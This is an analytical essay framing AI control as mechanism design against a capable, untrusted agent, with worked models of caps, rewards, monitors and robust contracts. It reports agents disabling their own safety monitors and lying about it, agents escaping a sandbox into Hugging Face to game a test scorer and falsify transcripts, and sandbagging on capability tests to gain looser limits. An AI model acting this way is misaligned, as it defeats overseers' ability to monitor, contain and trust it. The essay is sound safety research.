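# AI control as mechanism design against a stronger, untrusted agent

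## AI control described as a mechanism-design problem

AI control is the practice of using an AI model while limiting the harm it could do if its goals turned out to be bad. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as a set of safeguards that prevent harm even if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers who rely on control do not need to determine whether a model is misaligned. They assume that it may be, and design its permissions, its supervision and the consequences of its actions so that safety depends less on whether it is.

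Alignment is another approach to the same danger. The glossary of Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as building or changing an AI so that its behaviour, goals and values are as intended, and control as monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. Perfect alignment would make control unnecessary, but that is a demanding standard. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that handing an AI every decision makes sense only if the AI and the person are almost perfectly aligned. The proof already assumes that both are rational and that their reasoning is open to view. Anyone whose model falls short of that alignment has to withhold some decisions from it, and control is largely about which to withhold and how.

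According to FAR.AI's *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of the field's annual conference, control is attractive mainly because it turns safety into a question about capability. Whether a model can defeat a particular safeguard is easier to test than whether it means well. A developer can have a team of people play the untrusted model and try to cause the harm that the safeguards should stop, then measure how often they succeed. But the test covers only that team's level of ability, so its result may not hold for a more capable model.

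Developers already use arrangements of this kind. *ControlConf 2026* reports that, by spring 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents with frontier models that could read the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude Code had a mode in which a model, rather than the user, decides whether to allow each action the agent proposes. Singapore AISI still lists as an open research problem how people and weaker, relatively trusted systems can supervise stronger, untrusted ones. It also notes that nobody has verified the alignment of the supervising AI systems.

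### The vocabulary of mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules under which self-interested players will produce it. Its usual subjects are auctions, regulation and employment. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that it also fits AI agents, because they, like employees, know things that the person delegating the work does not, and may want different things from that person. Economists call the problem "adverse selection" when the agent hides what it is, and "moral hazard" when it hides what it does.

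The worked example is a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether the miner works hard, only whether the mine yields 2,000 dollars or 500. Hard work raises the chance of the higher yield from one third to two thirds. Under a flat wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit is 1,000 dollars. A 100-dollar bonus for the higher yield makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about 1,433 dollars, even though the owner still cannot observe the miner's effort.

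A few terms from mechanism design carry over to AI control. The *designer* is the person or organisation that sets the rules an AI model works under, and the *agent* is the model, which is capable and untrusted. A *mechanism* consists of the moves the rules permit and the outcome of each combination of moves. *Commitment* means the designer binds itself to the rules before the agent moves, so the agent can count on the stated consequences. A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if the agent does best for itself by behaving as the designer intends.

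The tools of AI control fit this scheme fairly easily. Permissions determine which moves are available to the agent. Monitoring determines what the designer can learn about those moves, and therefore what the consequences can depend on, since no rule can penalise an action that leaves no trace. An audit examines the work more closely, usually after the fact and on a sample, and the findings carry consequences. A *trusted model*, usually a weaker AI that the designer believes will not work against the designer, serves as an *overseer*. It checks the agent on the designer's behalf and may approve an action, refuse it or narrow the agent's permissions.

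*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) distinguishes an agent's capability, which is what it can do, from its authorization, which is what the mechanism lets it do. The two are easy to confuse, but a designer can badly misjudge an agent's capability and still have firm control over its authorization. Much of the case for AI control depends on this possibility.

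### When goals, abilities and knowledge are all unknown

The most direct application of this theory to control is *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) label preliminary. They consider a designer who does not know what the agent wants, which actions it can carry out or what it knows about the world. Together with the agent's own beliefs, these make up what they call its *type*. In an ordinary auction, the bidder only reports a value and the auctioneer decides who gets the painting, whereas an AI agent also takes actions of its own after the communication ends.

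The designer first commits to a mechanism. The agent, which knows its own type, then sends a report, and the mechanism returns a recommended plan. Next, the agent observes something about the world that the designer does not see and chooses an action. The agent's payoff is what it gets from the action itself plus any reward the mechanism adds. A reward of minus infinity stands for a prohibition.

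Bergemann and colleagues use "report" broadly. They count scores on safety evaluations, actions the agent submits for approval, interview answers, a track record from a probationary period and even behaviour during training, all of which come before the designer decides how much freedom to give the agent. AI companies' published safety policies are mechanisms in this sense because they tie deployment to evaluation results.

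Incentive compatibility then requires that the agent find it best to report honestly and, having reported, to obey. Checking each condition separately is not enough, because the agent can violate both together. For example, it can deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, gain looser permissions as a result, and then use its full strength. A bad score therefore proves little, but the designer can take a good score as proof of ability, because a weak model cannot pass a test that is beyond it.

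Their first general result is a version of the revelation principle. If the designer can reach an outcome with some mechanism, it can also reach that outcome with one in which the agent truthfully reports its type and then follows the recommendation. This greatly narrows the search for good mechanisms, though it does not guarantee that a good one exists. The result also shows only that the desired behaviour is *an* equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. There may be other equilibria, including worse ones. Bergemann and colleagues leave it to future work to rule them out, including those in which several agents collude.

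An AI's preferences can be read literally, as whatever training has reinforced, or more thinly, as shorthand for a stable pattern of choices. The thinner reading is enough for most of the theory, but it requires the pattern to be stable. Measured preferences can shift with the prompt, so the results hold only for a given set of instructions. An agent also does not have to understand the game to play it. If developers retrain models whose misconduct they catch and keep the others, selection favours models that misbehave only when they are unobserved, whether or not any of them reasoned about it.

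### A model with numbers

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small numerical model. The state of the world, θ, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The designer wants the agent's action to equal θ, while the agent wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the agent's *bias*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal. The agent sees θ before acting, but the designer does not. For example, a purchasing agent might know what each project needs, as a share of the largest possible budget, and always want to spend somewhat more.

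An agent with a bias of 0.3 that is free to choose the action always overshoots by 0.3, so the designer loses 0.3², or 0.09. A designer who knows the bias could instead ignore the agent and fix the action at one half, the best guess without any information about θ. The average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083. So if the only options are full freedom and no AI, the designer should do without this agent, even though it always knows the right answer.

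An upper limit on the action does better than either. With a cap of 0.7, the agent chooses freely while θ is below 0.4 and takes the action 0.7 for every higher θ. In the lower range it still overshoots by 0.3, which adds 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 to the average loss. In the upper range the action is too high for θ below 0.7 and too low for θ above it, and these errors add another 0.018. The total is 0.054, which is 40 per cent less than the loss from a free agent. The best cap is 0.7 because the action is fixed wherever the cap binds, and the best fixed action is the midpoint of that range of θ. In general, for a bias b below one half, the best cap is 1 − b and the loss under it is b² − (4/3)b³.

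Putting other biases into the same formulas gives the following losses for the designer.

| Bias | Agent free | Best cap | Fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The agent stops being worth using at a bias of about 0.29 without a cap and 0.5 with one. The cap removes a larger share of the loss as the bias grows, but the remaining loss still rises, until at 0.5 the designer gets nothing from the agent's knowledge. In this model, limiting the agent's options can guarantee that using the agent is no worse than not using it, but cannot make a badly biased agent useful.

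In theory, rewards work better than a cap. If the mechanism charges the agent 2b per unit of action, or 0.6 here, the agent's best choice is exactly θ and the designer's loss is zero. But the designer must know the bias, and the agent must care about the charge on the same scale as it cares about the action. If the designer believes the bias is 0.2 when it is really 0.3, the agent still overshoots by 0.1 and the loss is 0.01, which is far better than under the cap. If the agent is indifferent to the charge, the loss returns to 0.09, whereas a cap works regardless of the agent's motives, provided that it holds.

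### Adding what the designer does not know

It is generous to assume that the designer knows the agent's bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3, and the designer cannot tell which, the formula of Bergemann and colleagues puts the best cap at about 0.79. That cap is tighter than necessary for the unbiased agent and too loose for the biased one. The expected loss is about 0.030, which in this case is only slightly more than the 0.027 the designer could achieve by observing the bias and choosing the cap accordingly. The best cap depends on the average *squared* bias, so even a small chance of a large bias tightens the cap for every agent.

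Asking the agent for its bias does not help, since every agent would claim whichever bias got the looser cap. Testing its capability may help, depending on how capability and bias are related. In a hypothetical example with two AI models, the weaker cannot take any action above 0.75 and has a bias of 0.1, while the stronger can take any action up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. A designer who knew which was which would let the weaker one act up to its own limit of 0.75 and cap the stronger at 0.6. The stronger model therefore has an incentive to fail the capability test on purpose, so that it is mistaken for the weaker one and limited to 0.75 instead. If the two models are equally likely, the designer can do no better than a single cap of about 0.71 for both, so the test does not help.

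The problem disappears if more capable models are instead less biased. Higher scores then earn looser limits, so strong models have no incentive to look weak. Weak models cannot pass for strong ones, and the designer does as well as if it had known everything from the start. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results in general form. The first is the troubling one for AI control, which exists to handle the case where the most capable model is also the least trustworthy.

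In the model's last application, a trusted but weak monitor can read the agent's bias, for instance from its written reasoning, but does not know θ and cannot do the task. If the monitor shares the designer's preferences, the figures for an agent bias of 0.3 are those already given, except that a monitor that can only approve or refuse the agent refuses it, and the loss is 0.083. Suppose instead that the monitor has a slight bias of its own, 0.1 in the same direction as the agent's. If it can only approve or refuse, it approves, and the designer loses 0.09. If it can set a cap, it chooses 0.9 rather than 0.7, and the loss is about 0.063. If it can set rewards, it steers the agent to the monitor's own preferred action, and the loss is 0.01.

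In that example, giving the monitor more power looks better only because the agent is certain to be biased. If the agent is harmless 19 times out of 20, the designer's average loss is 0.0045 under plain approval but still 0.01 under a monitor that sets rewards, because that monitor imposes its own taste every time. Bergemann and colleagues then construct a menu of rewards that removes the loss entirely for any monitor whose bias stays within a known bound. If the monitor misstates the agent's bias, the menu gives the agent an incentive, in some states of the world, to take extreme actions that hurt the monitor more than the misstatement could help it. The result is impressive, but it assumes the monitor reads the agent's bias without error, which is a demanding assumption when the monitor is weaker than the agent.

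The analysis above simplifies the problem by assuming a biased agent. Such an agent wants an action slightly above the right one, and its interests overlap with the designer's across most of the range. An agent that actively seeks the designer's loss needs a different kind of analysis. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies delegation to an AI that is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, and leaves partial alignment for later work.

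The game is also played only once. In practice, a designer watches what the agent does and revises the rules, which gives the agent a reason to behave well now to gain freedom later. Tian extends the framework over time and treats future permissions as an incentive. In one worked case, the restrictions needed because the agent has hidden information fade over time, but those needed because it can take hidden actions do not necessarily fade. A long clean record is therefore not always a reason to loosen the rules.

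### The advantages on the designer's side

The agent in this model knows more than the designer and may be able to do more. The designer's advantages come from its position rather than its ability. It sets the agent's options, and the cap of 0.7 works because the agent cannot choose 0.8. It moves first by announcing a rule, but rewarding honesty is worthwhile only if the agent believes the designer will keep to that rule after hearing the report. It can also attach penalties, which in the equations have no upper limit and do not reduce the designer's payoff.

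Three more lie partly or wholly outside the numerical model. The designer can hide tests among real tasks, so that an agent unable to tell them apart has to treat any task as a possible test. Checking work may take much less effort than producing it, which would let a weak overseer judge a strong agent. The designer can also divide the work among several agents and set them against one another. Bergemann and colleagues show that rewards based on the gap between two agents' choices can bring the agents arbitrarily close to the right action, if their biases pull in opposite directions along a curve the designer knows.

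Each advantage has to be assessed separately against a more capable agent, starting with the power to set the options, because the others depend on it. If the agent can find a move that the rules did not foresee and still choose 0.8, the cap no longer constrains it, and the designer's loss rises from 0.054 back towards 0.09.

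## The rules on paper and the game the agent can actually play

Economists who design mechanisms usually assume that players choose only among the moves the rules allow. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Leonid Hurwicz (2007) asked what happens if they don't. He distinguished the *legal game*, which consists of the permitted moves and the outcomes the rules attach to them, from the *true game*, which consists of every move the players can actually make and the outcomes that actually follow. A purchasing agent with a spending cap of 0.7 can spend anything up to 0.7 in the legal game. In the true game, it may also be able to spend 0.8 by splitting an order between two accounts, and the outcome depends on whether anyone adds up the accounts.

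The two games can differ even when everyone obeys. Legislators can decide who is entitled to a pension, but somebody has to verify the claims, collect the money and pay it out. Hurwicz calls this work implementation, and enforcement is the part of it that deals with violations. An AI company that promises to suspend an agent after a serious violation likewise needs someone on duty who can suspend it.

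### Successful enforcement

Hurwicz considers enforcement successful when the outcomes of the true game make illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. In a strict version, every illegal move is worse for the player than some legal move, whatever the other players do. He finds this too demanding, since a person who normally obeys the law may lose by obeying it when everyone else cheats. This matters for AI control because developers often run many copies of a model at once, and rules that work against a single offender may fail when many offend together.

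The earlier budget example, with a bias of 0.3 and a cap of 0.7, shows how partial enforcement affects the designer's loss. Suppose the agent can break the cap but incurs a penalty each time. It has no reason to break the cap when θ is below 0.4. Above that, it gains (θ − 0.4)² by doing so, which reaches 0.36 when θ is 1. A penalty above 0.36 keeps the agent within the cap in every case, and the designer's average loss stays at 0.054. With a penalty of 0.09, the agent breaks the cap whenever θ is above 0.7, and the average loss rises to 0.072, halfway to the 0.09 loss with no cap. These figures assume that the designer catches every breach, which real inspections rarely do.

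Hurwicz argues that a Nash equilibrium needs enforcement. Some economists hold that it doesn't, because no player gains by departing from it alone, but the definition compares a player's move only with the other moves the rules allow. A player with nothing to gain from those may still gain a great deal from an illegal move. These economists also take for granted that somebody will produce the promised outcomes.

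His objection applies directly to incentive compatibility, which is an equilibrium property. A proof that an agent does best by reporting honestly and then obeying applies only to the legal game. It does not cover an agent that can alter its test results or collect the reward without doing the work.

### Who guards the guards

Those who enforce rules have interests of their own. The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. If the answer is a second set of guards, they need a third, and so on. Plato was more hopeful, and in the *Republic* Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz notes that the regress is a practical problem even if each guard can watch several others, because guarding capacity eventually runs out. AI control faces the same regress whenever one model checks another.

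Hurwicz thinks Juvenal was too pessimistic, because many rules work reasonably well. Sometimes a physical barrier enforces them. His examples are a device that slashes the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, and banishment to an island without a boat. He considers such barriers perhaps the least important way out of the regress. They matter more in AI control, because the agent runs on machines that the designer controls, and the designer can withhold a network connection or a password. OpenAI has built such a barrier, called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software that runs a research model requests permission from Control Room before producing each answer. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it recovers. This arrangement assumes that the barrier works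 as its builders believe and that the agent cannot tamper with it or run outside it. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room.

Hurwicz puts more weight on people who sincerely support the rules, such as an honest judge. He calls them *intervenors*. An intervenor needs both the inclination to uphold the rules and the power to make others comply. In AI control, safety staff and trusted models have this role. A trusted model may have the inclination but lack the power, because a model too weak to understand what the agent is doing cannot tell which actions to refuse. But sincerity is not always necessary. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, and he thinks it reasonable to believe they acted out of ambition and to protect themselves from blame.

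Voters can also end the regress. If the police are corrupt and their supervisors hold elected office, citizens can vote the supervisors out, which gives the supervisors a reason to make the police behave. A company's board, a regulator or the public might do the same for AI control, but each would need to learn of a failure and have the power to remove those responsible. Outside assessors can help with the first requirement, but only as far as the company gives them access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. One assessor, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation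 with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Finally, the guards can watch one another in a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. This needs only three guards, but Hurwicz makes it conditional on the watching actually producing honest behaviour. AI models that review one another's work form a similar arrangement. It fails if the guards collude. If their abilities differ, at least one guard must also be watching a stronger one, because guards who were each at least as able as the one they watched would all be equally able. The designer therefore still needs a way for a weaker guard to judge a stronger guard's work.

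### Reshaping the game

Barriers and guards are part of the true game, so the agent may be able to act on them. An agent *reshapes the game* when it changes something the designer meant to keep fixed. It may make a move outside the rules, such as entering a system it has no permission to enter. It may change the consequences of a move, for instance by disabling the alarm that a forbidden action would set off. Or it may influence the designer's later choices by misrepresenting its abilities or record, so that the next rules suit it better.

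The definition depends on effects rather than motives, which is useful because motives are often unclear. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports two cases from October 2026. One agent, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI could not say whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring. In either case, both agents changed the consequences of a later violation.

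An agent's influence over the designer's later choices counts as reshaping the game only if the agent falsifies or hides information the designer relies on. An agent that earns more freedom through honest work also influences those choices, but in a way the rules encourage. Without this distinction, every competent agent would count as reshaping the game.

A king who can dismiss his judges is a harder case. Suppose the constitution binds the king to the law but also lets him dismiss any judge. He can then legally change the consequences of his other moves, because judges who know they may lose office for ruling against him may rule in his favor, even if he never dismisses anyone. Hurwicz's test for successful enforcement would not reveal this problem, since the king has little need of illegal moves. The legal game itself is flawed, and the remedy is to remove his power to dismiss judges.

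An AI model that writes its overseer's software may be in a similar position. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged to production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that the company can attribute to Claude. It is probably conservative, because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines were not written by people either. It covers the whole codebase, so it does not show how much of the software that monitors Claude was written by Claude.

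The agent is allowed to write that software, and doing so does not change the game as long as the software works as the company specified. But the permission also gives the agent an opportunity like the king's, and one that is harder to see. Everyone notices when a judge loses office, but a monitor that misses certain actions may look like it has an ordinary bug. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, claude.ai. That is valuable, but a flaw deliberately disguised by a capable author would presumably be harder to find than an honest mistake.

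The case also exposes a gap in the definition of reshaping the game. Anthropic reports that code review has become a bottleneck because people cannot keep up. A company in that position may decide to check less. The agent would then have influenced its overseer's choices just by working fast, without falsifying anything. This weakens control, but the definition does not cover it.

### Moves that nobody listed

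There is a general argument that no mechanism can be safe against a sufficiently capable agent. A proof that an agent does best by obeying compares obedience only with the alternatives the designer listed. If the agent has another option that it prefers to obeying, the proof does not apply. A stronger agent has more such options, because it can usually do whatever a weaker one can and will also find combinations of steps the designer never considered. If the rules stay fixed, the gap between the legal game and the true game therefore widens as the agent becomes more capable.

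Being unsure which actions a particular agent can carry out is a milder problem than failing to think of an action at all. The framework of Bergemann, Koh and Morris allows for the first problem, but the designer must still be able to describe the possible agents, and those descriptions can't include a move that nobody has thought of.

Written arguments for safety have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that such rigour is difficult for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

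Some guarantees cover moves that nobody listed. Tian cites economic research, including work by Carroll from 2015, on employers who do not know everything their agent can do. One approach is to pay the agent a fixed share of the output. Suppose a worker keeps 10 per cent, and the owner knows only that the worker can produce 1,500 dollars' worth at a personal cost of 30 dollars. The worker would gain 120 dollars that way, and will switch to a method the owner doesn't know about only if it leaves the worker at least as well off. Even if that method costs the worker nothing, it must produce at least 1,200 dollars' worth, so the owner is guaranteed at least 1,080 dollars whichever method the worker uses.

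The minimum depends on two assumptions that a misaligned agent may break. The first is that the worker does not value a harmful method for its own sake. If it did, it would accept less than 120 dollars to use that method. The second is that the worker cannot falsify the output figure, even in a way the designer did not foresee. A payment rule can handle unforeseen ways of doing the work only if that figure is accurate.

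Technical limits on access offer a better answer. The designer can list the permitted connections and block everything else, without having to list the forbidden moves. An agent on a computer with no network connection cannot send an email, however clever its plan. A barrier removes the illegal move from the true game, whereas a penalty leaves it there and makes it unattractive, so with a barrier, as with the cap, the agent's motives do not matter. This is the strongest reason to think a designer can control an agent that knows more than the designer does.

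But people design barriers too, and they can overlook flaws in them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes a move to offline environments for training and testing. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Such exercises let a developer repair flaws before an untrusted agent uses them, but they cannot rule out flaws that only a stronger model would find.

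The other difficulty is that an agent needs access to do useful work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that Claude now routinely gets enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do grows as capability and access expand. OpenAI similarly contains a model most firmly before it has much to do. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes containment in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, as the safeguard for research, and alignment tests and close monitoring as the safeguards once staff use a model internally. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that staff can by then give the model access to the wider internet, workplace messages and the company's code.

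Once an agent has access to a system, the designer still has to limit what it may do there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of an agent that handled a gym's reservations. Its permissions specified which part of the booking system it could use, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a particular person, action, resource and condition, and narrowing the permission whenever one agent passes work to another. This brings back some of the original problem, because the designer has to anticipate which permitted actions could do harm in which circumstances.

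### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious public test of these ideas came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had intended each to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

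METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could pass tasks they could not solve. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not improve their scores. An agent acts on the game it believes it is playing, so a designer who considers only the true game may fail to predict what a mistaken agent will do.

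The agents used moves outside the rules and also worked on falsifying the record of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI uses tests like these to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a successful deception could also have affected the company's later choices.

The incident is strong evidence that capable agents find moves their designers did not foresee. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. In early July the company closed the routes it knew about, but by 8 July the agents had found others. In September, after further repairs, another agent reached the internet during training.

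The incident is weaker evidence against AI control as a whole. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards and without its monitors of the agents' written reasoning. In a later evaluation, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT product reduced the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, although such an attack remains a possible move in the true game. OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity with its newer monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident, so they may do less well against a different one.

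Enforcement also depends on what people do after an alert. A team at OpenAI had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the problems of early July did not grasp how significant this was. In the September case, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the agent ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. These are failures of implementation in Hurwicz's sense, and a company can correct them. The Insider reports that Control Room now stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

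Some agents behaved like intervenors. OpenAI found that several recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. The attack went ahead anyway, so a designer cannot count on well-behaved agents to restrain the others without giving them the means to do so.

Outsiders depend largely on OpenAI for what they know about all this. Three researchers spent six days on its premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that its judgement calls in drafting reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting investigators in. It stands by its findings, including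 that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score. If that is right, the incident gives little indication of what equally capable agents would do if they aimed to cause harm.

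## What it means to assume the worst about the agent

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get a better test score. A designer writing rules for the next agent does not know what goal it will pursue, and the advice to "assume the worst" does not specify how bad the worst is.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to rewrite inefficient software to free up computing hours. The agent might be *self-interested* and want computing hours for a project of its own, or it might be a *saboteur* that wants only to harm the company. The two may be equally capable and give identical answers in an interview, but only the self-interested agent will work for a share of the hours it saves, because the saboteur has no use for them.

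### Four models of the agent

In the simplest model, the designer knows the agent's goals. Suppose a company knows that its agent is self-interested, and that the agent's only good method saves 1,500 hours but leaves the agent worse off by the equivalent of 100 hours. A bonus of 101 hours for saving 1,500 is enough to persuade the agent to use the method, and the company keeps 1,399. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a similar agent, which divides its computing capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task. The agent weighs the business income it would lose by diverting one more unit of capacity against the gain in its score on that task. Each further gain takes more capacity than the last, so the agent eventually stops diverting capacity, whereas a saboteur would continue.

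A designer who does not know the agent's goals can assign a probability to each possible goal. If the company would lose 5,000 hours to a saboteur and gain 1,000 from a self-interested agent, it gains on average as long as the chance of sabotage is below one in six. This calculation is only as reliable as the estimated probability, which is hard to estimate for a new kind of AI.

When the designer could only guess at probabilities, it can list the goals and abilities it cannot rule out and judge each rule by its worst result across the list. Each possible agent still pursues its own goal. For example, the company might be sure that a self-interested agent wants hours without knowing what methods it will find.

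The most pessimistic model is a pure adversary, whose gain is exactly the designer's loss. People also call this a worst case, but it differs from the worst case over a list of goals because rewards no longer work. The saboteur values a reward only to the extent that providing it harms the company, so any reward it wants would harm the company before the saboteur did any work.

### What a share of the output guarantees

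Robust mechanism design looks for the rule with the best worst-case result over everything the designer cannot rule out. The 101-hour bonus does badly by this standard because the agent gains only one hour from the method the company knows about, so it will switch to any method that gains it slightly more. That could be a free gamble with a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,500 hours and a 99 per cent chance of saving none. On average, the gamble gains the agent 1.01 hours and the company about 14.

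A fixed share does better, as in the earlier example of the worker who keeps 10 per cent. If the agent receives a third of whatever it saves, the known method leaves it with 400 hours after its costs, and the company, which keeps the other two thirds, is sure of at least 800 on average. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, uses the same 400 and 800 to introduce his main theorem, that no other payment rule guarantees the company more than the best fixed share of output. That share is the square root of the ratio of the known method's cost to its output. Here it is about 26 per cent, which raises the guarantee to about 825 hours.

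Under any payment rule, the designer can be sure only that the agent will expect to earn at least what it could from the known methods. This guarantees the designer a minimum income if the designer's income is at least some constant plus some multiple of the agent's pay. Carroll shows that every rule with a positive guarantee satisfies a relation of this kind. He then replaces the rule with a linear one for which the relation holds exactly. The linear rule pays the agent at least as much as the old rule at every level of output, so the least the agent will accept does not fall, and neither does the designer's minimum. If the linear rule pays something even when output is zero, the designer can drop that fixed payment without changing what the agent does.

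The theorem assumes that the agent's pay cannot be negative. An agent with hours of its own could give up to 1,400 of them for the job and keep everything it saved, but an AI model usually has no hours to give. Offering a menu of contracts does not improve the guarantee, but drawing the contract at random can, because no single hidden method is the worst for every contract in the draw. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) proves that this advantage can be arbitrarily large, even if the designer knows only one useful method.

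A fixed share is attractive for AI control because the guarantee does not shrink as the agent becomes more capable. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the designer.

This holds only if the agent gets nothing from a method apart from its pay. Carroll allows for some private benefit if the designer knows an upper limit on it. Suppose the agent could secretly keep up to 500 of the hours it saves. His formula then puts the company's best guarantee at about 203 hours instead of 825, and the best share rises to 63 per cent because the agent needs a larger reward for honest work when it could steal instead. If the agent could keep 1,400 hours or more, which is the whole net gain from the known method, no contract guarantees the company anything. Carroll says his model does not suit cases in which the agent might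 "steal all the output".

Incentives therefore depend on containment. A barrier that limits theft to 500 hours makes a worthwhile contract possible again. If the agent is a saboteur, the guarantee fails even when theft is impossible, because the agent values the company's failure more than any share of the hours.

### Uncertainty about how biased the agent is

Bergemann and colleagues put probabilities on the agent's goals. In their numerical model, when the agent has complete freedom, the designer's loss is the square of the agent's bias. If the designer is unsure of the bias, the expected loss is the average squared bias, which equals the square of the mean bias plus the variance of the designer's belief about it. An agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4 has a mean bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, so the expected loss is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

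They call low variance *interpretability*, because work on understanding AI models narrows the range of biases the designer has to consider. Some training methods may improve a model's average behaviour while making its remaining faults harder to predict. When the agent has complete freedom, squared mean bias and variance count equally, so a method that lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01 leaves the designer no better off.

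A cap on the agent's actions changes how mean bias and variance trade off. The best cap still depends only on the sum of the squared mean bias and the variance, but the loss under that cap doesn't depend on that sum alone. If the bias is certain to be 0.4, the loss is about 0.075. If it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, the loss is slightly lower, about 0.073, even though the mean is the same and the designer knows less. The cap limits the damage if the bias is 0.5, and the designer benefits from a less biased agent if it is 0.3.

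The comparison is between two training methods, so it is not a reason to avoid studying a particular model. A designer who could find out whether the bias was 0.3 or 0.5 before choosing the cap would reduce the expected loss to about 0.069.

Alignment and interpretability also make each other more valuable. When the designer is nearly certain of the agent's bias, a small increase in variance raises the loss by about 0.7 times that increase if the mean bias is 0.1, but by only 0.1 times if the mean bias is 0.3. The less biased agent has a looser cap, so a precise belief about its bias preserves more of its freedom. These results assume a symmetric belief and a cap that lies above every possible bias. They apply to agents that overshoot, not to an agent that wants the opposite of what the designer wants.

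### Relying on an AI that may be hostile

Two recent papers allow for a chance that the AI is aligned but plan for the possibility that it is a pure adversary. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a person who takes advice from an AI. The AI reports truthfully with a known probability, and otherwise it can send any message. The person chooses the policy that does best if the untruthful messages are the most harmful ones possible. They stress that the person is cautious because no message can be ruled out, and need not believe the AI is hostile.

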